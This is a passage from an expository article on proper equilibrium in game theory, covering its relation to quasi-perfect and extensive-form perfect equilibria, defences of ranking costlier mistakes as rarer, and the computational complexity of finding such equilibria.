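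Jean-François Mertens thought quasi-perfect equilibrium "far superior" to extensive-form perfect equilibrium. A quasi-perfect equilibrium is also perfect in the normal form, so it never uses strategies that are weakly dominated there. Blume and Meier are less satisfied with the concept. In *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium* (2019), they consider a single player who can either take a payoff of 1 immediately or move on and then choose between 1 and 0. Quasi-perfection permits moving on, which they find odd when mistakes are possible.

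### Van Damme's theorem

Van Damme proved that a proper equilibrium of a normal-form game induces a quasi-perfect equilibrium, and therefore a sequential equilibrium, in every game tree with that normal form. Kohlberg and Mertens published the version for sequential equilibrium in 1986. The proof turns a comparison of complete plans, which are the rows and columns of the payoff table, into a comparison of actions at a single information set.

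1. **Move to the tree.** Take an ε-proper equilibrium of the table. At an information set *h*, consider the player's plans that allow play to reach *h*, and give each action the share of their total probability that belongs to plans choosing it. Every plan has positive probability, so these shares exist at every information set.
2. **Improve a plan.** Suppose that, against the other players' trembling strategies, the best continuation that starts with action *b* earns less than the best one that starts with action *a*. Take any plan that allows *h* and chooses *b* there. Change it from *h* onwards, so that it chooses *a* and then continues optimally. The two plans earn the same when play misses *h*, and the new one earns more when play reaches *h*, which happens with positive probability. So the new plan earns strictly more in the table.
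3. **Apply properness.** The old plan has at most ε times the probability of the new one. If the player has *K* plans in all, adding up those that choose *b* shows that *b* has at most *K*ε times the probability of *a* at *h*.
4. **Let ε shrink.** *K* stays fixed, so the probability of *b* at *h* goes to 0. In the limit the player uses only actions that begin an optimal continuation against the others' trembles, which is what quasi-perfection requires.

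Step 3 proves slightly more than the theorem needs, because it also ranks the mistakes at each information set. Every proper equilibrium of the table induces a quasi-proper equilibrium, which is a quasi-perfect equilibrium whose trembles have this ranking. Etessami notes that van Damme had already observed this.

In the example, player 1 earns more from top than from bottom whether player 2 plays L or R. In an ε-proper equilibrium, bottom therefore has at most ε times the probability of top. Player 2 then prefers L, so player 1 prefers top, and (Top, L) is the only proper equilibrium.

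Hillas and Kohlberg's other tree shows the benefit of working from the table. Here player 1 first decides whether to play top. If not, player 1 chooses between bottom and out, and player 2 moves knowing only that player 1 didn't choose out. The payoff table is the same, but (out, R) is now quasi-perfect. Player 1 never chooses directly between top and bottom, so we can let player 1 slip to top with probability ε² and to bottom with probability ε. R is then player 2's better reply, and out is player 1's best choice. (Out, R) is even quasi-proper in this tree, because out is better than bottom at the later decision and better than top at the earlier one.

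An analyst who applies quasi-perfection to a tree may get a different answer if the tree shows the same choices in a different order. Finding one proper equilibrium of the table gives an answer that is credible in all of these trees. The guarantee covers trees whose tables are the same except for duplicate strategies. Adding a mixture of existing strategies as a new row can change which equilibria are proper.

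The name also fits because van Damme used proper equilibrium to prove that every game tree has a quasi-perfect equilibrium. He took a proper equilibrium of the table, which exists by Myerson's theorem, and carried it over to the tree. Etessami later gave a direct proof from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

### How far the converse holds

A quasi-perfect equilibrium of one tree need not be proper. For example, (out, R) is not proper, though it is quasi-perfect in one tree and not in another with the same table. An equilibrium is proper if the same trembles make it quasi-perfect in every tree with the same table. If the trembles can vary from tree to tree, an equilibrium can be quasi-perfect in every tree without being proper.

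Mailath, Samuelson and Swinkels proved the positive result in *How Proper is Sequential Equilibrium* (1997). As van Damme states it, a converging sequence of fully mixed profiles induces a quasi-perfect equilibrium in every game tree with a given semi-reduced normal form if and only if the sequence supports its limit as a proper equilibrium. The semi-reduced normal form merges plans that differ only at information sets they themselves rule out.

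Hillas (1996), in *On the Relation Between Perfect Equilibria in Extensive Form Games*, proves a slightly stronger version by constructing a tree from the sequence. The proof sorts each player's strategies into groups. The first group contains the strategies whose probabilities don't vanish, the second contains those whose probabilities don't vanish relative to the strategies that remain, and so on. In the tree, the player first decides whether to use a strategy from the first group, then, if not, whether to use one from the second, and so on. The trembles put almost all the probability on stopping at each group. For this to be quasi-perfect, the strategies in a group must all earn the same amount, and at least as much as any strategy in a later group. A strategy that earns less than another must therefore be in a later group, with a probability that vanishes relative to the better one's,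 which is Myerson's condition.

Hillas also shows that the converse fails if the trembles can differ from tree to tree. The counterexample is the equilibrium (A, V) of the following game. Here player 1 chooses a column and player 2 chooses a row, and player 1's payoff still comes first in each cell:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **V** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **W** | 3, 1 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 2, 1 |
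| **X** | 3, 1 | 2, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Y** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| **Z** | 1, 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

When player 1 almost always plays A, player 2 earns more from W and from X than from Y, so properness requires player 2 to play Y much less often than either. Player 1 earns more from B than from C exactly when W is more likely than Y, and more from B than from D exactly when X is more likely than Y. Player 1 must therefore play C and D much less often than B. B is then more likely than C and D together, so player 2 earns more from Z than from V. Player 2 would therefore hardly ever play V, which means (A, V) is not proper.

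The argument works only if Y is much rarer than both W and X, and no tree guarantees both conditions. Leaving V and Z aside, suppose player 2 first decides whether to play W and, if not, chooses between X and Y. If X is slightly better than W, then W is a mistake at the first decision and may have probability ε², while Y is a mistake at the second and may have probability ε. In that case, Y is more likely than W. Something similar happens however the tree arranges the choices, and Hillas shows that (A, V) is quasi-perfect in every tree with this table.

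### Mertens's voting game

Proper equilibrium does not imply extensive-form perfection. In Mertens's 1995 example, two players agree on what a good decision is and vote on which of them should make it. If both vote for the same player, that player decides. If each votes for the other, the good decision is made automatically. If each votes for themselves, a fair coin toss determines who decides. The player who decides doesn't learn whether they were chosen by the vote or the coin. In Hillas and Kohlberg's version, a good decision gives both players a payoff of 10, while a bad one gives 0 to the player who made it and 1 to the other.

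Voting for yourself and then deciding well weakly dominates voting for the other player. The two strategies do equally well if the other player would decide well or votes for you. If the other player votes for themselves and would decide badly, voting for yourself gives you 5.5 on average and voting for them gives you 1. Deciding badly is worse still, so each player has only one undominated strategy, and the only proper equilibrium is for both to vote for themselves and decide well.

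Suppose that either player, if chosen, would decide badly by mistake 1% of the time. If the other player votes for themselves, voting for yourself gives you an expected payoff of 9.905 and voting for the other player gives you 9.91, because you would slightly rather the other player made the mistake. If the other player votes for you, the payoffs are 9.9 and 10 respectively. Voting for the other player is therefore better in both cases. The same is true for any player who is at least as likely to make a mistake as the other, and there is always at least one such player. So in every extensive-form perfect equilibrium, at least one player votes for the other with certainty.

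No equilibrium of this game is both proper and extensive-form perfect. Blume and Meier give another game in which no equilibrium is both quasi-perfect and extensive-form perfect, and conclude that the two concepts have no common refinement. Miltersen's restriction to normal-form games is therefore essential, because no concept whose equilibria always exist could be the mother of all refinements for game trees. However, the conflict depends on ties between payoffs. For almost all payoffs in any given tree, the sequential, quasi-perfect and extensive-form perfect equilibria are the same.

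### Forward induction

Quasi-perfection asks whether players will behave sensibly from each point onwards. It doesn't ask what a player's earlier move reveals about their plans. Reasoning from past moves to intentions is called forward induction, and van Damme has an example in which a proper equilibrium violates it. Player 1 can stay out and get 2, or go in and play a game in which each player chooses "strong" or "weak":

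| | weak | strong |
|---|---|---|
| **out** | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **in, strong** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **in, weak** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

The profile in which player 1 stays out and player 2 plays strong is proper. Against strong, going in and playing weak earns player 1 about 1, while going in and playing strong earns about 0. The second mistake is worse for player 1, so properness requires it to be much less likely. If player 1 goes in, player 2 should therefore expect weak, and strong is the best reply to weak.

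Going in and playing weak can never earn player 1 more than 1, while staying out guarantees 2. A rational player who goes in must therefore intend to play strong, hoping to get 3. Player 2 should see this and play weak, which makes going in worthwhile. Properness does not capture this reasoning because it ranks mistakes by how much payoff they lose at the equilibrium being tested, where going in and playing weak loses less than going in and playing strong. If we delete the strictly dominated plan of going in and playing weak, playing strong becomes weakly dominated for player 2 and the equilibrium is no longer even perfect. So a strictly dominated strategy can still sustain a proper equilibrium, although the dumb strategy in Weibull's entry game could not.

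### Stable sets and extended proper equilibrium

Kohlberg and Mertens wanted a solution that respected both forward induction and credible play, and concluded that it would have to be a set of equilibria. Their stable sets must survive every small tremble, whereas a perfect equilibrium has to survive only one sequence of trembles. A closed set of Nash equilibria is stable if every game with sufficiently small trembles has an equilibrium near the set, and no closed proper subset has this property. In Mailath's game with columns L, M and R, neither (T, L) nor (B, L) survives every tremble, but the two together form a stable set because at least one of T and B is optimal for any trembles.

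Stable sets exclude the equilibrium in which player 1 stays out of the strong-weak game, and they contain no weakly dominated strategies, but they can fail to include credible play. Van Damme describes a three-player game, due to Faruk Gul, with a stable set in which one player takes an outside option, even though the only credible solution is for that player to go in. Kohlberg and Mertens also defined fully stable sets, which must survive a larger class of perturbations. These always contain a proper equilibrium, which is van Damme's formal requirement for credible play, but they can include dominated strategies. Mertens later avoided both problems by defining stable sets that consist of perfect equilibria and include at least one proper equilibrium.

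Proper equilibrium is not the strongest concept, even among those that select single profiles of a payoff table. Milgrom and Mollner's *Extended Proper Equilibrium* defines a refinement of it that also compares one player's mistakes with another's. This refinement always exists and coincides with proper equilibrium in two-player games, but it can be stricter when there are three or more players.

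The table below gives the main implications. "Perfect" again refers to the payoff table.

| Concept | What it implies | What it does not imply |
|---|---|---|
| Extended proper | proper | extensive-form perfect |
| Proper | perfect; quasi-proper in every tree with that table | extended proper, with three or more players; extensive-form perfect; forward induction |
| Quasi-proper | quasi-perfect | proper |
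| Quasi-perfect | perfect; sequential | quasi-proper; extensive-form perfect |
| Extensive-form perfect | sequential | perfect; quasi-perfect |
| Sequential | Nash | perfect; extensive-form perfect |
| Stable set | no weakly dominated strategies | contains a sequential equilibrium |
| Fully stable set | contains a proper equilibrium | no weakly dominated strategies |
| Mertens's stable set | all members perfect, at least one proper | every member proper |

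## Is it right to assume that costlier mistakes are rarer?

Proper equilibria induce credible play in every game tree only because properness ranks each player's mistakes by cost. Van Damme (1991), in *Refinements of Nash Equilibrium*, reports Myerson's case for the ranking, which has three steps:

1. Players sometimes play a strategy by mistake.
2. They try harder to avoid mistakes that cost them more.
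3. The costlier of two mistakes is therefore much rarer, and in the limit its probability is a vanishing fraction of the other's.

All refinements based on trembles assume that players sometimes make mistakes, and it is plausible that they make costlier mistakes less often. Myerson's condition is much stronger, because it requires the probability of a costlier mistake, relative to that of a less costly one, to go to zero as the trembles vanish. If people make a mistake that costs 10 half as often as one that costs 5, they are trying harder to avoid the costlier one, but the ratio stays at one half. Myerson's condition also applies however small the difference in cost, even if that difference shrinks to zero along with the trembles.

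### Paying to avoid mistakes

One way to test the third step is to model the effort. In *Control Costs* (1987), van Damme studies games in which players receive their usual payoffs minus a cost that depends on how well they control their actions, and then lets these costs become infinitesimal. According to *A Strategic Foundation for Proper Equilibrium* (Kleppe, Borm and Hendrickx, 2012), his work shows that control costs do not justify properness.

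A simple cost function makes the difficulty visible. Suppose a player whose pure strategies earn $v_1, v_2, \dots$ chooses probabilities $x_1, x_2, \dots$ to maximise

$$\sum_k x_k v_k+\varepsilon\sum_k \ln x_k$$

The second sum makes it infinitely costly to rule out any mistake completely. At the best choice, the player can't gain by moving a little probability from one strategy to another, so $v_k+\varepsilon/x_k$ is the same number λ for every strategy, and

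$$x_k=\frac{\varepsilon}{\lambda-v_k}$$

If there is a single best reply, λ approaches its payoff as ε goes to 0, and a mistake that loses *d* has a probability of about ε/*d*. A mistake that loses 10 is then about a tenth as likely as one that loses 1, however small ε becomes. This is consistent with the second step but contradicts the third.

Other cost functions punish large mistakes more heavily. If the player instead pays $\varepsilon\sum_k x_k\ln x_k$, each strategy's probability is proportional to $e^{v_k/\varepsilon}$. For any fixed difference in payoff, the ratio between two probabilities now does vanish. But refinements often turn on differences that other players' trembles create, and those aren't fixed. Consider this game:

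| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **B** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

T weakly dominates B, and the column player loses 1 by playing R. With ε = 0.1, the column player plays R with probability of about 0.000045, so B costs the row player 0.000045 on average. This is far too little to be worth any effort, and the row player plays B 0.9995 times as often as T. As ε goes to 0 the two become equally likely. The limit puts probability one half on a weakly dominated strategy, so it isn't even perfect, let alone proper. (The logarithmic cost leaves B with a probability of about 0.38.)

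If avoiding mistakes takes effort, players have no reason to work at avoiding trivial ones. *Evolution and refinement with endogenous mistake probabilities*, which uses a model similar to van Damme's, requires much less than Myerson does. It argues that in a coordination game with two equilibria, any reasonable theory should make mistakes less likely at the equilibrium where players lose more from them.

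### Choosing a back-up

Kleppe and colleagues object that Myerson's players are passive, because their mistakes are ordered by payoff and not by the players' own decisions. They replace mistakes with obstacles. Each action is unavailable with some small probability, so a player decides beforehand on a first choice, a back-up, a second back-up, and so on. If the probability is 0.1 and there are three actions, the player uses the first choice 90% of the time, the first back-up 9% and the second back-up 0.9%. In the remaining 0.1% of cases no action is available, and everyone gets zero. A fall back proper equilibrium is a limit of equilibria of this larger game as the obstacles become rare.

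Apart from rescaling and letting each player have a different ε, this is Kohlberg and Mertens's game of orderings with a new story. A player puts the better of two back-ups first, however small the difference, because choosing the order takes no effort. The second back-up is much rarer than the first because reaching it takes one more obstacle. The story therefore explains why the ratio vanishes and why the size of the loss doesn't matter, neither of which control costs could explain.

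Every game has a fall back proper equilibrium, and all such equilibria are proper. With two players the two concepts coincide. With three, Kleppe and colleagues give a game with a proper equilibrium that obstacles can't support. It is optimal for all three players only if, approximately:

- player 3 uses the first back-up at least twice as often as player 2 does;
- player 1 uses the first back-up at least as often as player 3 does;
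- player 2 uses the *second* back-up at least five times as often as player 1 does.

Let ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ be the players' obstacle probabilities. The first two conditions make ε₁ at least 2ε₂. A second back-up requires two obstacles, so the third condition is ε₂² ≥ 5ε₁², which makes ε₂ more than twice ε₁. These inequalities can't both hold. Myerson's definition avoids this contradiction because it allows player 1's worst mistake to be arbitrarily rare.

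For two-player games, then, properness can be derived from players' choices if the obstacles to different actions are independent. If whatever prevents a player's first choice also prevented the first back-up half the time, the second back-up would be about as common as the first, and the ratio of their probabilities would no longer vanish. The derivation also explains only mistakes that happen because an action is unavailable. It leaves open whether people who simply slip would also make costlier mistakes less often.

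### Beliefs instead of mistakes

Another defence does not rely on mistakes. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991), in *Lexicographic Probabilities and Equilibrium Refinements*, represent a player's beliefs as a list of probability distributions over the opponent's strategies. The first distribution is the player's main theory of what the opponent will do, the second is a fallback theory, and so on. The player compares strategies by their expected payoffs under the first distribution, uses the second only to break ties, and the third only to break the ties that remain. One of the opponent's strategies is "infinitely more likely" than another if it first gets positive probability earlier in the list.

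In two-player games, these lists yield three of the concepts in turn. All three require that the first level of each player's list match the opponent's actual strategy, and that every strategy a player uses be optimal given that player's list.

- With no further condition, the result is Nash equilibrium.
- If every strategy of the opponent must appear somewhere in the list, the result is perfect equilibrium.
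- If the lists must also respect preferences, the result is proper equilibrium. To respect preferences, a player must consider one of the opponent's strategies infinitely more likely than another whenever the opponent strictly prefers it.

Blume and colleagues illustrate this with the following game, here in the layout used by Asheim (1999), in *Proper Consistency*:

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
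| **U** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **M** | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **D** | 0, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 3 |

In the equilibrium (M, C), suppose player 1's list is C, then L, then R, each with probability 1 at its own level. Against C, M and D both earn 2 and U earns 1. The second level breaks the tie: against L, M earns 1 and D earns 0, so M is player 1's best choice. The game is symmetric, so if player 2's list is M, then U, then D, player 2's best choice is C. All strategies appear in the lists, so (M, C) is perfect.

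However, player 2's list puts U ahead of D, even though player 1 prefers D to U at the first level, by 2 to 1. A list that respects this preference must be M, D, U. C and R still tie against M, but R earns 3 against D and C earns only 2, so player 2 would switch to R, and (M, C) is not proper. The equilibrium (D, R) is proper, with the lists R, C, L for player 1 and D, M, U for player 2.

We can turn a list into trembles by giving its levels weights such as 0.99, 0.0099 and 0.0001, and letting the later weights shrink relative to the earlier ones. Blume and colleagues prove that this works and that, conversely, any sequence of trembles in a finite game contains a subsequence that comes from such a list.

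On this reading nobody has to make mistakes. A player only has to allow that the opponent might do something else, and have a view about which departures to take more seriously, so there is no need to explain how people control their errors so finely. But the third step of Myerson's argument remains as an assumption about beliefs, and a player could reasonably think that two inferior strategies with nearly equal payoffs are about equally likely. With three or more players, everyone must also hold the same beliefs about any given player, and must treat different players' choices as independent in a strong sense that Blume and colleagues themselves find "perhaps not totally compelling".

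In an equilibrium, players also know each other's beliefs. Frank Schuhmacher dropped this requirement to define *proper rationalizability*, in which players still make costlier mistakes much less often. Asheim gives a two-player version that uses only beliefs. In it, both players take every strategy of the opponent into account and respect the opponent's preferences, both are certain that the other does so, both are certain that the other is certain of it, and so on.

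In the game above, this is enough to settle everything:

1. M weakly dominates U, so player 1 prefers M to U. Likewise, player 2 prefers C to L.
2. Player 1 works this out and considers C infinitely more likely than L. D earns more than U against both C and R, so player 1 prefers D to U. By the same reasoning, player 2 prefers R to L.
3. Player 1 works this out too and considers R infinitely more likely than L. D ties with M against C and beats it against R, so player 1 prefers D to M. Player 2 prefers R to C.

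Asheim proves that any strategy used in a proper equilibrium of a two-player game is properly rationalizable. In almost all games where players move one at a time and see every earlier move, properly rationalizable strategies lead to the outcome found by reasoning backwards from the end of the game. So some of what properness achieves doesn't require players to have settled on an equilibrium, though it still requires the assumption that costlier mistakes are rarer.

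### Strategies that should make no difference

A ranking of mistakes depends on which mistakes are on the list. Blume and colleagues show that a proper equilibrium remains proper if we delete the strategies a player likes least in it. But in the game with an outside option and a choice between strong and weak, the dominated plan (going in and playing weak) was player 1's second choice rather than the last, and deleting it left the equilibrium no longer proper.

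Adding a strategy can matter even if the player could already have played it. Van Damme describes a game in which player 1 either takes an outside option worth 2 or plays a version of matching pennies. These payoffs fit the description:

| | heads | tails |
|---|---|---|
| **out** | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **heads** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **tails** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Player 1 always prefers to stay out, so player 2's choice matters only if player 1 goes in by mistake. If player 2 played heads more often than tails, heads would be the less harmful mistake for player 1. Player 1 would then play tails much less often than heads, and player 2 would do better to play tails. The same argument with heads and tails swapped rules out player 2 playing tails more often. In the only proper equilibrium, player 1 stays out and player 2 plays heads and tails with equal probability.

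Now suppose that we write one of player 1's mixed strategies into the table as a fourth row. Player 1 tosses a coin to decide between staying out and playing heads, which gives these average payoffs:

| | heads | tails |
|---|---|---|
| **coin** | 1.5, 0 | 1, 0.5 |

Against any fully mixed strategy of player 2, the coin row earns player 1 more than heads or tails does, so it is by far player 1's most likely mistake. Player 2's best reply to that mistake is tails. In the only proper equilibrium of the new table, player 1 stays out and player 2 plays tails for certain. The two tables have no proper equilibrium in common, even though player 1 can do nothing new in the second.

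Kohlberg and Mertens objected to this kind of result. Players can always randomise, so they argued that a solution should depend only on the *reduced* normal form, which omits any strategy that duplicates a mixture of others. But no theory that picks a single profile can meet this requirement and also guarantee credible play in both trees. If player 1 first decides whether to stay out, credible play requires player 2 to mix equally in the original game and to play tails once the coin row is available. The objection therefore applies to every single-profile concept that guarantees credible play, not just properness. Sets of equilibria, which Kohlberg and Mertens preferred, can avoid the conflict, because player 1 stays out in both games and the only difference is how player 2 would respond to a move that a rational player 1 never makes.

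But this makes properness look like a rather poor account of actual mistakes. How often player 1 plays heads by mistake shouldn't depend on whether an analyst has added a coin toss to the table.

Koriyama and Núñez (2013), in *Hybrid Procedures*, find a similar conflict with the repeated deletion of weakly dominated strategies. Different orders of deletion can leave different strategies, but in their game every order leaves (M, L):

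| | L | R | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 2, 3 | 0, 4 | 1, 0 |
| **M** | 2, 2 | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 2, 3 | ½, 4 | ½, −1 |

L strictly dominates C, so we eliminate C first. Without C, M weakly dominates T and B. Once we eliminate those, only M is left, and player 2 prefers L to R.

(M, L) isn't proper. If player 1 almost always plays M, player 2 gets about 0 from C and −1 from R, so C is the smaller mistake and properness requires it to be much more common. T is better than M against C, so player 1 should switch to T. In the proper equilibria of this game, player 2 plays L, and player 1 plays M only about 80% to 83% of the time, which makes C and R equally bad for player 2. Player 2 then gets about 2.2 instead of 2.

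The disagreement is about why player 2 might depart from L. If she does so deliberately, she would never choose C, since L is always better, and this favours M. If she does so by mistake, she is more likely to play C than R, which favours T. Koriyama and Núñez show that the conflict disappears if the deletions can lead to a single profile and the game meets a condition on ties, which roughly requires that whenever one player is indifferent between two strategies, the others are too. This game fails that condition because player 1 is indifferent between T and M when player 2 plays L, but player 2 gets 3 from one and 2 from the other.

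### Mistakes by different players

If players make worse mistakes less often because they try harder to avoid them, a mistake that doesn't lower one player's payoff should be more common than a mistake that greatly lowers another player's. Properness doesn't require this, because it only ranks mistakes by the same player. The omission is harmless in two-player games, since each player has only one opponent whose mistakes matter.

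It matters in auctions. Milgrom and Mollner (2017), in *Equilibrium Selection in Auctions and High Stakes Games*, consider the generalized second-price auction, which search engines have used to sell advertising. The highest bidder gets the slot with the most clicks, the second-highest gets the next slot, and so on. Each winner pays, per click, the bid of the next bidder down. The following numbers illustrate the problem:

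| Bidder | Value per click | Bid | Clicks won | Price per click | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 15 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 110 |
| **B** | 10 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 40 |
| **C** | 6 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 20 |
| **D** | 1 | 1 | 0 | – | 0 |

This is a Nash equilibrium. B would have to bid more than 8 to win the top slot, and would then make only 20. B could bid anything between 2 and 8 without changing the result, so B's choice within that range depends on what the others might do by mistake. Compare bids of 4 and 4.5 in two cases:

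- A bids 4.2 by mistake. This costs A nothing, because A keeps the top slot at the same price. With a bid of 4.5, B would win the top slot at 4.2 and make 58 instead of 40.
- C bids 4.2 by mistake. If B has bid 4, this costs C 10, because C moves up a slot but pays 4 per click. B would make 36 in the third slot. With a bid of 4.5, B would keep the second slot, pay 4.2 and make 29.

Raising the bid gains B 18 if A makes its mistake and loses B 7 if C does. Considering only these two mistakes, 4 is the better bid only if C's mistake is more than about two and a half times as likely as A's. Properness allows this, even though C's mistake is expensive and A's is free. If free mistakes are more likely, B should raise the bid, and the same argument applies until the bid reaches 6. A would then pay 60 for the top slot instead of 40, and B would no longer envy A. Earlier work on these auctions had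 imposed this no-envy condition directly, and Milgrom and Mollner show that properness does not imply it.

Under Milgrom and Mollner's *extended proper equilibrium*, from 2021, everyone considers a mistake that loses nothing in equilibrium more likely than one that loses something, whoever makes it. This comparison doesn't require a common scale for different players' payoffs, because a loss of zero is zero on any scale. Milgrom and Mollner also characterise the concept through a larger, symmetric game whose players come from a common pool. If these players all tremble in the same way, and as properness requires, their play in the original game is an extended proper equilibrium.

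The 2017 paper used a different refinement, *test-set equilibrium*, which assumes that a free mistake by one player is more likely than any costly mistake or any two mistakes together. Unlike extended proper equilibrium, it doesn't exist in every game, but the paper explains why costly mistakes might be rare, which is that players review their decisions when the stakes are high. Each player proposes a strategy and can then replace it for a small fee. A mistake that costs more than the fee is worth correcting, so it survives only if the review also goes wrong. A free mistake isn't worth the fee. Milgrom and Mollner prove that when the fee is small enough, a version of quasi-perfect equilibrium in the game with reviews yields exactly the test-set equilibria of the original game. The reviews explain why costly mistakes are rarer than free ones across all players, but not why a mistake that costs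 2 should be rarer than one that costs 1.

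## What it means to compute a proper equilibrium

Every finite game has a proper equilibrium, but the existence proofs don't give a practical way to find one. Myerson's proof relies on Kakutani's theorem, which guarantees that a fixed point exists but doesn't show how to find it. Kohlberg and Mertens's game of orderings is finite, but a player with 20 strategies has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings, while the payoff table of a 20-by-20 game contains only 800 numbers. Whether a more efficient method exists depends on the type of game and on the form the answer should take.

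### What counts as an answer

For two-player games, computing a proper equilibrium can mean listing its exact probabilities, because if the payoffs are rational, some proper equilibrium has rational probabilities. A three-player game with rational payoffs may not have even a Nash equilibrium with rational probabilities, as Nash pointed out in his original paper.

It fails in the following three-player game. The players sit in a circle, and each goes in or stays out. A player who stays out gets 0. A player who goes in gets 1 if the left neighbour stays out, −1 if the left neighbour goes in and the right one stays out, and −3 if both go in.

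A player whose left-hand neighbour is certain to stay out should go in, and one whose left-hand neighbour is certain to go in should stay out. So if one player's choice were certain, everyone's would be, and the choices would have to alternate around a circle of three, which is impossible. All three players must therefore mix, which requires them to be indifferent. If the left-hand neighbour goes in with probability *q* and the right-hand one with probability *r*, going in earns 1 − 2*q* − 2*qr*. This is zero for all three players only if they all go in with the same probability *x*, where

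$$2x^2+2x=1,\qquad x=\frac{\sqrt3-1}{2}\approx 0.366$$

This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, and it is proper because it is fully mixed. But *x* is irrational, so an algorithm can't write it out as a fraction or a finite decimal.

One could compute an approximate equilibrium instead of an exact one. Zhang and colleagues call a profile a δ-almost equilibrium if no player can gain more than δ by deviating, and a δ-near equilibrium if it lies within distance δ of an exact equilibrium. In the circle game, a probability of 0.366 for every player is within 0.0001 of the exact equilibrium, so it is a 0.0001-near equilibrium.

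An almost-equilibrium need not be near any equilibrium. A player who can choose between payoffs of 1 and 0.999 loses only 0.001 by always taking the smaller one, but the only equilibrium is to always take the larger one. With a small enough δ, every almost-equilibrium of this game is near the equilibrium. *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points* (Etessami and Yannakakis, 2010) proves that some δ ensures this closeness in every two-player game, and that the δ required is never unreasonably long to write down. With three players it can be unreasonably long, because payoffs then involve products of two opponents' probabilities, which in effect allows repeated squaring to be built into a game. Squaring 1/2 ten times gives a number less than 10⁻³⁰⁸, and squaring it twenty times gives a decimal that starts with more than 300,000 zeros. The paper shows that even with a tolerance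 this small, an almost-equilibrium can differ by almost 1 in some probability from a game's only equilibrium.

The "almost" notion has a more basic problem for proper equilibria. In Myerson's three-by-three game, (2, 2) is a Nash equilibrium, so neither player gains by deviating. It fails to be proper only because strategy 1 does slightly better than strategy 2 when the opponent makes worse mistakes less often. This advantage shrinks to zero with the trembles, so any fixed tolerance would eventually exceed it, and (2, 2) would count as almost proper.

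Fixing a small ε and asking for an ε-proper equilibrium doesn't avoid irrational numbers. Etessami and colleagues point out that in some three-player games all ε-perfect equilibria are irrational. In the circle game, for example, the irrational profile above is the only ε-perfect equilibrium, and so the only ε-proper one, for any ε below 1/4. With three or more players, the usual task is therefore to find a rational profile within distance δ of a true proper equilibrium.

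With two players, the answer can be a symbolic proper equilibrium, as Hansen and Lund define it, which contains more information than exact probabilities do. It gives each pure strategy a polynomial in ε as its weight, and scaling each player's weights to sum to 1 must produce an ε-proper equilibrium for every small enough ε. In Myerson's game, the weights 1, ε and ε², used earlier to construct ε-proper equilibria, are such an answer. Anyone can check it by computing the payoffs with ε left as a symbol. When ε is small, each payoff difference has the same sign as its term with the lowest power of ε, so we can rank the strategies and compare the ranking with the weights.

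Letting ε go to 0 gives the equilibrium (1, 1). Someone given only (1, 1) has no evidence that it is proper.

### Polynomial time and NP

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. For a normal-form game, the input is the payoff table and its length is the total number of digits in it. An algorithm that takes *n*² steps needs 10,000 for an input of length 100, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰. Computer scientists treat a problem as feasible if a polynomial-time algorithm can solve it, and call the class of such problems P.

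NP is the class of problems whose solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time, even if finding them takes much longer. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a much faster way to find such a group than trying every possible one.

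Complexity theorists compare problems using reductions. A reduction converts any instance of problem A into an instance of problem B in polynomial time, and converts a solution of the B instance back into a solution of the original. If A reduces to B, a fast algorithm for B gives a fast algorithm for A. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Thousands of problems are NP-complete, including the friends problem and satisfiability, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes a logical formula true. Either all of them have polynomial-time algorithms or none do. The question of which is true, known as P versus NP, was still open in early December 2026.

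An NP-complete problem might still be easier than people had thought. The Exponential Time Hypothesis stated that satisfiability takes exponential time even for formulas with three variables per clause, and OpenAI refuted it in October 2026. The new algorithm, described in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), still takes far longer than polynomial time. Completeness results don't depend on the hypothesis, because they only show that some problems are at least as hard as others.

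Finding a Nash equilibrium is unlikely to be NP-complete. *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, by Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, credits the argument to Nimrod Megiddo. Suppose we could turn any formula into a game whose equilibria show whether the formula is satisfiable. Every game has an equilibrium, so for an unsatisfiable formula, an equilibrium of its game would be a short, easily checked proof that no assignment works. If all unsatisfiable formulas had such proofs, NP would equal coNP, which most researchers don't expect.

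### PPAD and FIXP

Christos Papadimitriou introduced the class PPAD for search problems that, like this one, always have a solution. It consists of the problems that reduce to one called End of the Line. An example of that problem has 2¹⁰⁰ points, each labelled with 100 binary digits, and two short programs that compute the next and previous points, if any, for a given point. The points form separate lines and loops. Given the start of one line, the task is to find another point where a line starts or ends. One must exist, because the given line has to end somewhere. But following it could take about 2¹⁰⁰ steps, and nobody knows a shortcut that works for all such programs.

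Etessami and Yannakakis proved that PPAD is also the class of problems that reduce to finding an exact fixed point of a piecewise linear function, meaning one built from addition, multiplication by constants, max and min. An example is max(1/4, 1 − 2*x*) on the interval from 0 to 1, whose only fixed point is 1/3. If the constants are rational, such a function always has a rational fixed point.

If a function can also multiply and divide variables, its fixed points may all be irrational. For example, the only fixed point of 1/(2 + 2*x*) between 0 and 1 is (√3 − 1)/2, the probability from the circle game. FIXP is the class of problems that amount to finding an exact fixed point of a function built from addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, max and min. Because a computer can't always print the exact answer, Etessami and Yannakakis also defined FIXPa, the class of problems that require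 only a rational point within a given distance of a fixed point.

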